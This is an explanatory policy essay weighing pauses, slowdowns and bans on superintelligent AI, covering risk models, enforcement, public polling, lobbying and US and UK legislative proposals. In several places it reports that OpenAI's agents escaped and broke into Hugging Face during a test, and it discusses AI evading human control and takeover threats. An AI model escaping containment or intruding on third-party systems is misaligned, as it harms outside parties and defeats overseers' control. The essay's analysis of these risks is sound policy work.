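Suppose the company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows its original development path up to a year late. Its computing power quadruples each year, so after a year's delay it can follow that path with an eighth of its chips instead of half, and use the chips this frees for safety research too. The risk falls to 8%, even if safety research is somewhat less productive than the scenario assumes. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have got from AI services over five years,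 including all the value from the first two.

A fall of 67 percentage points would justify far more than a year's delay. But the 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan fitted the productivity of safety research to the same group's judgements. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as in the scenario, no plan can keep the monthly risk near 1% without making the company more than a year late. The model is therefore more useful for deciding how a company should use a delay than for estimating how much the delay would reduce the risk.

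Gan also distinguishes the danger of running a powerful model, which adds up every month it is in use, from the danger of training a stronger one, which arises each time a company does it. A company that goes through the same models at half speed trains just as many and runs each for twice as long, so without extra safety work, a slowdown could increase the total risk. If companies used all their chips to serve customers during a pause, safety researchers would have time to think but no chips for experiments.

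#### Whether researchers need stronger models

Bostrom thinks a pause is most valuable late, once a company has an AGI but has not released it widely. He expects a "safety windfall" then, because researchers could study the actual system instead of guessing from weaker ones, and could use it to help with their research. In his model, safety progress is very fast for some weeks or months and fairly fast for about another year, then slows as the easier problems run out. The best pause at that stage often lasts between a few months and a few years. In some cases he would speed up development beforehand to reach the windfall sooner.

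This is a stronger version of Nora Belrose's complaint that researchers could learn little from GPT-4. But it only works if a company can study its most dangerous system without losing control of it. OpenAI's agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a pause between testing and release may come too late. The company would also have to recognise the right moment and stop just when its model had become most valuable, and a government that waited for that moment could easily miss it.

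Researchers also have plenty of work to do on existing models. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, who helps build OpenAI's models and knows how much work on them remains. He believes that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share safety standards.

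### The innovation objection

Opponents of the Sanders–Casar bill argue that the benefits of AI are much better established than its dangers. ITIF's September 2026 statement says the benefits are "already tangible" while many of the worst risks "remain speculative". Its president, Daniel Castro, wants Congress to strengthen safety research, testing and security work as AI becomes more capable. He says a sweeping ban would give up much of AI's promise because of predictions about what AI might become.

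Others have made the same case against different limits. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) quotes the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, as warning that a moratorium by one country would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies" and help China. In *Congress Shouldn't Stop AI Innovation* (2026), Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, criticised Sanders's call for a halt to data centres and wrote that no amount of regulation will stop AI development.

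Castro's comparison is lopsided because it sets the tangible benefits of existing models against speculative dangers that mostly come from models that don't exist yet. A cure for ageing is as speculative as an AI takeover, and both would need an AI far more capable than today's. If we set aside everything speculative, a ban on superintelligence alone would sacrifice very little, because nobody has benefited from superintelligence yet. Castro's objection is much stronger against the bill's list of precursor traits, which would probably outlaw products that people use now.

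Advocates of a limit also say that narrower AI could provide much of what people want from superintelligence. One reader in the LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's paper called the choice between superintelligence and no progress a false dichotomy, because people can use AI ambitiously without giving it general intelligence and autonomy. If narrower systems could prevent two-thirds of the deaths that a superintelligence would, the break-even figure for a year's delay would fall from 0.75 to 0.25 percentage points.

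Bostrom doubts that AI just short of AGI would lower death rates quickly, because new medicines must go through clinical trials and then reach people around the world. Those obstacles would also slow a superintelligence's medicines, at least at first, and governments could reduce some of the obstacles during a delay. But he accepts that better treatments for ageing would make a longer wait worthwhile, and thinks AI might help to find them. A delay would therefore do much less harm if it left medical AI alone than if it stopped it. This is a reason to prefer a targeted prohibition, or a pause with a high threshold, to a total ban.

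### Surveillance, power and permanence

Governments would have to enforce any delay, a difficulty the calculations so far leave out. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Work might move underground or to less careful countries. A national security exemption might shift AI from companies to armed forces, with less public oversight and a greater risk of a coup. He also mentions the overhang, and the chance that campaigning for a pause makes some people radical or violent.

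Enforcement requires surveillance, but some rules need much less of it than others. Inspectors can enforce a limit on training runs mostly by monitoring chips. A rule that reserves a share of computing power for safety research requires somebody to decide which experiments count as safety research. Gan notes that a limit on the monthly risk of catastrophe would require outside assessors to estimate that risk. Inspectors need more access to judge research than to count chips, and officials get more discretion. A long global halt would go further still, since MIRI's draft treaty would have governments track what researchers work on.

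Restricting AI development also gives power to whoever grants permission. Officials who decide which companies may build advanced AI could reward their friends, and a government that controlled the only permitted project would have a tool that no opposition party could match. Ball's fear of tyranny is largely about this. A pause can also protect the companies that are already ahead. If a government stopped new training runs above 10^25 operations but let companies keep selling existing models, the leaders would still have models trained with perhaps a hundred times that many. A newcomer could legally catch up only through better methods.

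A restriction may also outlast its reason. Bostrom suggests one way this could happen even if everyone acts sensibly. The people who decide when to lift a halt are usually neither very old nor very sick, so they can afford to wait, and so can their successors. Even a small chance of this adds a lot to the expected cost. Suppose legislators plan a two-year pause, but there is a one in ten chance that it lasts 30 years. Its expected length is

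0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 30 = 4.8 years

and the fall in risk needed to justify it rises from 1.5 to about 3.6 percentage points. An end date that takes a fresh vote to extend removes much of this cost. A permanent ban with no lifting condition, like the one in the Sanders–Casar bill, has all of it.

Bostrom is least worried about a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead, because it needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up, which also means it would probably be short. If two countries are level, he thinks both might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors confirm that their biggest data centres are idle. This would be far less intrusive than a permanent worldwide ban.

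#### Power without restrictions

Leaving companies alone can also concentrate power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that a small group could use AI to take complete control of a country or an AI company, and then make that control permanent. This could happen before an AI could seize power for itself, because the AI would have help from people who already have money, official positions and soldiers. A later superintelligence could not be relied on to restore the balance, since the same group would control it. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office makes the argument more bluntly, saying the bill would stop "AI oligarchs".

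Concentrated power would also reduce the benefits of superintelligence. In Bostrom's model everyone lives longer, but one of his readers asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires lived to 1,400. Average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours, a gain that would hardly justify any risk of extinction.

Supporters and opponents of restrictions therefore often fear the same thing. A regulator has advantages over a company, at least in a democracy, because courts can overrule it and voters can replace the politicians in charge. But those checks are weakest for secret military projects, which a national security exemption would allow to continue. Ending that exemption would require governments to admit inspectors to their most closely guarded sites.

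## Public opinion, party politics and lobbying

Pollsters working for very different sponsors have found that most Americans want tighter limits on AI. It is much harder to tell which limits they want, because a voter who supports a ban in one poll may choose a milder option if another poll offers it.

### Banning, pausing, slowing or regulating

The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, about two weeks before it released its statement against superintelligence. According to the institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64% thought superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, 30% said never and 34% would allow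 it once it was safe. (The institute donates to Transformer's publisher.) So fewer than a third wanted a permanent ban like the one Sanders and Casar later proposed.

Respondents to the same survey were almost as wary of "expert-level" AI, which is closer to AGI. 17% said nobody should ever develop it, and another 40% wanted to halt its development until it was controllable. Many people who oppose superintelligence would therefore also stop systems that a targeted prohibition allows.

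The institute also found 64% support for an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe, and 73% support for "slow, heavily regulated" development. At least 37% must have supported both (64 + 73 − 100), though development cannot be paused and slow at the same time. Some of these respondents may have wanted one after the other. Others were probably expressing general unease, which can easily look like support for a particular policy in a survey.

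Two polls from September 2026 covered superintelligence more directly. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% of 1,000 registered voters surveyed by the communications firm Bryson Gillette opposed companies building AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything. The progressive polling firm Data for Progress surveyed more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders–Casar proposal shortly after its announcement. Common Dreams reported that 68% supported a temporary pause on advanced AI with a permanent ban on superintelligence, while 25% opposed it. Support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and 63% among Republicans.

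That 68% is more than twice the share who had said "never" to superhuman AI a year earlier. Some people may have changed their minds, but the later question also combined a ban with a pause, so anyone who wanted only the pause had to accept or reject both.

Support for a halt looks much smaller when people can choose a slowdown instead. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, gave American adults four options for the pace of AI development. Stopping work on powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated got 30%, and slowing down got 47%. Twelve days earlier, CBS News had published a poll, *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), and reported in its full title that Americans "want to slow development but not stop it".

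A slowdown has had majority support for years. Public Citizen, a group that favours regulation, lists two earlier polls in its *AI Polling Memo* (2026). In August 2023, YouGov found that 72% of voters preferred slowing AI down, and in March 2026, Ipsos found that 66% of Americans agreed that it needed to slow. In October 2026, the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, found that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the speed about right and 8% too slow (Barbara Ortutay and Linley Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026).

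These questions differ too much to establish a trend, but the answers give no sign that the Hugging Face break-in in July turned a divided public against AI. Quinnipiac provides more direct evidence because it asked the same question before and after the break-in. In September, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March.

The word "regulate" attracts the most support, though how much depends on the trade-off or alternative the pollster presents. In August 2026, 59% of Americans told Rutgers researchers that AI should be strictly regulated because of its risks, while 25% preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation (Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 2026). In a Quinnipiac poll, 86% said companies should have to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".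 Both questions mention a trade-off, but only the Rutgers question offers a rival policy and a reason to choose it. In a May survey by the Annenberg center, nearly two-thirds of respondents, including majorities in both parties, said the government had done too little, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

### What happens to a ban when standards are on offer

The most careful test of these wording effects is the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The institute, a think tank that polls on advanced AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on 10 and 11 June 2026 (margin of error 4.2 points) and made them choose between pairs of policies.

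| The choice | Chose the first | Chose the second |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| A ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| A ban on more powerful AI, or mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |
| No local data centres, or data centres with no AI rules | 57% | 21% |
| No local data centres, or data centres with AI guardrails | 38% | 47% |

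Support for the ban falls by 42 points when the alternative changes from no regulation to mandatory standards, while support for keeping out data centres falls by 19. The AI Policy Institute concludes that people who choose a ban over no regulation are mostly objecting to leaving AI unregulated, which seems right. The "ban" it asked about was in effect a pause, because it would have barred systems more powerful than today's only until research proved them safe. Respondents still preferred standards by three to one.

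Supporters of a ban can fairly object to how the institute described the standards. It offered voters guardrails that would prevent AI from helping to make bioweapons or evading human control, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a very capable model won't evade human control. The description assumed the standards would work, and voters who chose them might have answered differently if told that they could fail.

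In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control of it. Since 66% preferred standards to a ban, at least 48% of voters (82 + 66 − 100) must have held both views. The two are compatible, because a voter can reject a halt at today's level of ability but want companies stopped at a later one, much as Aguirre's licence would do. The 82% is probably inflated, because people tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when nobody presents the other side.

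### When the question mentions China

In a December 2025 Fox News poll, about eight in ten registered voters chose a careful approach that manages AI's risks over rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). This is evidence against the expectation, common among opponents of restrictions, that voters will change their minds once they think about China.

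Other pollsters have found that competition matters less to the public than in Washington. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June and found that 43% thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, while 22% thought it not too or not at all important.

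But a "careful approach" is easy to support, since it doesn't require anyone to let China win. A harder question would be whether people still wanted American companies to stop if Chinese companies carried on, as might happen under the Sanders–Casar bill. The eight-in-ten majority for care is little evidence of how people would answer.

A treaty is the obvious solution, but the parties disagree about international coordination. In a May 2026 poll, 51% of registered voters said the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries, and 49% said it should act independently. About six in ten Democrats favored coordination, while about six in ten Republicans favored acting independently (Fox News, 2026). A month later, the AI Policy Institute found more support for coordination, with 55% in favor of coordinating with allies on standards and 26% against. Because China is not an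 ally, this is weak evidence of support for an agreement with China, which would matter most.

### How much voters care

AI ranked last of 13 issues in a September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered voters. Gold (2026) reports in *The public wants a say in AI development* that the poll was for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a New York Democrat who had run for Congress as an advocate of AI safety laws. The result is more believable because Bores, whose organisation paid for the poll, had good reason to hope AI would rank higher.

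One explanation is that most people don't expect AI to change their own lives very much. YouGov (2026) reports that only 19% expected it to affect their lives a great deal in a poll for *The Economist* at the end of May. Those who do worry are often thinking of jobs and the economy rather than superintelligence. In the AP-NORC poll, people were about as likely to want the government to prioritise protecting workers as keeping AI under human control. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation found that voters tend to worry more about economic disruption than about AI escaping control.

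Americans are more worried about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. In a Quinnipiac poll, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Asked which concerned them more, 52% said people using AI to harm humanity and 33% said AI agents doing so by themselves. A ban on superintelligence addresses the danger from AI agents more directly than the danger from human misuse.

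Politicians seem to expect AI to become a more important political issue, as do 74% of voters surveyed by the AI Policy Institute. In September, Maryland Governor Wes Moore announced a plan to regulate AI, and California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered faster action on a state law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies. Both are Democrats and possible presidential candidates in 2028, Fortune reported. Few people in the AP-NORC poll thought either party was better at handling AI, and 67% disapproved of President Trump's record on it.

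### An alliance with different reasons

The people who want to restrict superintelligence come from both ends of American politics, but they agree on less than it seems. Sanders wants to take power from a few very rich men. In June 2026 he proposed a public investment fund, paid for by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. The fund would make sense only if those companies stayed valuable. Steve Bannon signed the 2025 statement because he worried that workers would come to live on handouts. He might see a public fund that paid dividends to everyone as part of that problem.

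The conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck also signed the statement, as did religious leaders who worry about human dignity. Safety researchers mostly want to avoid losing control of AI. These groups can oppose superintelligence together today because nobody can build it safely. If somebody learned how, the researchers might be satisfied, but Sanders would still be concerned about who owned it, and the religious leaders about what purpose people would have.

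Walker notes that Sanders and Bannon had already united against data centres. That may be the easier basis for an alliance, since a voter can oppose a data centre next door without having an opinion about superintelligence.

The opponents are just as varied. Think tanks such as ITIF emphasise lost benefits, investors such as David Sacks suspect regulatory capture, and Nvidia has a commercial interest in selling chips. On the right, The Patriot Post's *Sanders Wants to Criminalize AI* (2026) argues that China would break any agreement and compares the idea to failed attempts to cut carbon emissions. It also argues that a new agency would be "more of a problem than any realistic threat from the technology itself". The article concedes that opposing AI has become popular, but wrongly describes the bill's pause as applying to all AI development.

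Critics who care most about present harms, such as Timnit Gebru and her co-authors, don't fit on either side. They don't object to restricting AI companies, so they might support a data centre limit that investors would oppose, but they share those investors' doubts about the danger of superintelligent AI.

Many of the sharpest disagreements are between people who all want some limit:

| Who | What they would accept | What they reject |
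|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | A worldwide halt to large training runs | Anything that lets those runs continue |
| Sanders and Casar | A pause and a permanent ban on superintelligence | A slowdown, as too weak |
| Gary Marcus | A temporary pause and a new AI agency | A permanent ban by one country |
| Alliance for Secure AI | An enforceable deal between the United States and China | The Sanders–Casar bill as written |
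| Dario Amodei | A slowdown, with power for the government to block unsafe models | A general pause |
| ITIF | More safety research and testing | A sweeping ban |

The Future of Life Institute asked for a pause in 2023 but has since moved towards a targeted prohibition. Its announcement of the 2025 statement said that signatories wanted controllable AI tools "rather than slowing down AI development", in Hardin's words. A targeted prohibition is attractive partly because it lets people support AI while opposing superintelligence, a position that is harder for supporters of a pause to explain.

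These differences make it difficult to turn a large majority into a law. Suppose 30% of legislators want a halt, 45% want a slowdown with mandatory standards and 25% want neither. Three-quarters want tighter restrictions, yet a halt would fail by 30 to 70 unless the middle group preferred it to doing nothing. Standards would also fail, by 45 to 55, if supporters of a halt refused to vote for them because they considered them too weak. These figures are invented but close to the 30% and 47% in Quinnipiac's poll.

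### The money

Companies and investors that oppose strict AI laws have much more money to spend on elections than groups that want such laws. They spend it mostly through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with a candidate.

The largest AI-focused super PAC, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 and raised $125 million by the end of that year. Its early donors included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta separately set aside $65 million for state elections. On the other side, former congressmen Chris Stewart, a Republican, and Brad Carson, a Democrat, founded Public First to support candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's political arm in February 2026. Public First hoped to raise $50 million in all, less than half of what Leading the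 Future raised in 2025.

Leading the Future, the better-funded side, wanted a single national framework to replace the growing number of state AI laws. Public First wanted safety and transparency rules and limits on chip exports. Neither campaigned for or against a ban on superintelligence. Leading the Future's main aim has little public support. Only 16% of voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey would bar states from regulating AI, making it the least popular proposal tested.

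Leading the Future's first target was Bores, who lost his race for Congress. As a state legislator he had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, which requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. By February 2026 the super PAC had spent about $1.1 million on advertisements against him, and a group linked to Public First had spent $450,000 supporting him.

This is the clearest result for either side, but it doesn't show that the money decided the race. Bores was running in a crowded Democratic primary in Manhattan, where voters had many other reasons to choose someone else. The attacks also made him much better known. The more important effect may be on other legislators, who now know that sponsoring an AI safety law can bring a million dollars of hostile advertising. This effect is hard to measure because it would involve legislators deciding not to introduce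 bills.

William Lawrence, a co-founder of the climate group Sunrise Movement, won the Democratic nomination for a House seat in Michigan in August 2026, partly by appealing to fears about data centres, according to Common Dreams. A month later he called for a pause on both AI models and data centre construction, saying that even a 5% chance of disaster was too great. His win suggests that a candidate with such views can win a primary, though local anger about data centres probably helped him more than any argument about superintelligence.

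### What Congress might pass instead

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals that would regulate frontier AI without banning superintelligence, none of which had become law. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had revised her FRONTIER Act, and Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, had proposed the MONITOR Act. The SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft, with one Republican backer.

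All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None would override stronger state laws, which would disappoint donors to Leading the Future. The bills differ in when the government could act and what a company would have to do first.

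| Proposal | What the government could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Evaluate models and block dangerous ones | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Withhold approval, without which a company could not release an advanced model | A rule about release may miss models that a company only uses itself |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Put evaluators inside companies, block dangerous models and limit how fast capabilities grow | Most measures would take 18 months to start |

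Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let a company release a model unless officials found it dangerous, while Schiff's MONITOR Act would make the company wait for permission. If evaluators could not tell whether a model was safe, it would probably reach the public under Trahan's bill but not under Schiff's. This difference matters a great deal at present because tests often give no clear answer. A year earlier, Ball and Tegmark had argued about who should bear this burden of proof.

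The MONITOR Act is also closest to what voters say they want. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 68% preferred a formal review, like the one for new drugs, over a lighter approach, and 65% preferred mandatory over voluntary review. But a requirement for approval before release would not have covered the unreleased model behind the Hugging Face break-in.

The SAFE AI Act draft deals with that case better. Government evaluators working inside OpenAI might have acted on the warnings that the company missed. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, so Hugging Face could have sued OpenAI for its losses without relying on a promise of good conduct. It is the only one of the three that could put a slowdown into law, because it would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Amodei had asked for much of this in November.

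The draft's weakness is the 18-month delay before most of its measures begin. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028. If the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 is even roughly right, the limits on growth would begin after they were most needed. If AI develops more slowly, 18 months is a reasonable time to hire evaluators and write rules that survive a court challenge.

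None of the proposals explicitly bans superintelligence. A company whose model passed the evaluations could go on to build stronger ones. Someone who trusts evaluations will see this as the right way to regulate, but Yudkowsky and Soares do not trust evaluations. The power to block a dangerous model could still prohibit superintelligence in practice if the regulator decided that no superintelligence could pass.

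The most immediate obstacle is the January deadline, which all three proposals share with the Sanders–Casar bill. Trump could also veto whatever Congress passed. He met AI company leaders at a summit in late September, but Mousicos notes that his administration has mostly avoided regulating the industry.

Sanders has not moved towards the milder bills. In a Senate speech in early December, he called AI a "national emergency" and again demanded a pause and a ban. Newsweek's headline said that he "declares" an emergency, but only a president can do that with legal effect. His persistence may help Trahan and Schiff, because a bill that requires permission looks moderate next to one with 20-year prison terms. It could also hurt them if opponents manage to describe every restriction as a version of his ban.

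### A campaign in Westminster

The British group ControlAI, led by Andrea Miotti, privately briefs members of both houses of Parliament one at a time, then asks them to support a short public statement. By December 2025 more than 100 had supported it, including the former defence secretary Des Browne and the Conservative peer Zac Goldsmith.

The statement is milder than Miotti's own call for a prohibition. It says that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, praises specialised AI for science and medicine, and asks the government to introduce binding rules for the most powerful systems. The Labour Party had promised such rules before it won the 2024 election, so its members could sign without contradicting their manifesto. This made the statement easy to support, but its 100 signatories would not necessarily vote to ban superintelligence.

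The government answered that a range of rules already regulates AI in Britain. This is true of many uses, since data protection and medical device laws also apply to AI products. But the government's reply doesn't address the statement, because those laws cover how people use a system and were not written to stop a company from training one it cannot control.

A British law alone would also have a limited effect, because American and Chinese companies do most frontier training. But Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and Parliament could make rules for any company that sells AI in Britain. For its supporters, the campaign is probably more valuable for its effect on diplomacy. Ministers who have promised to raise AI safety when Britain leads the G20 will find it harder to ask other countries for binding rules if they have not yet brought any to Parliament.
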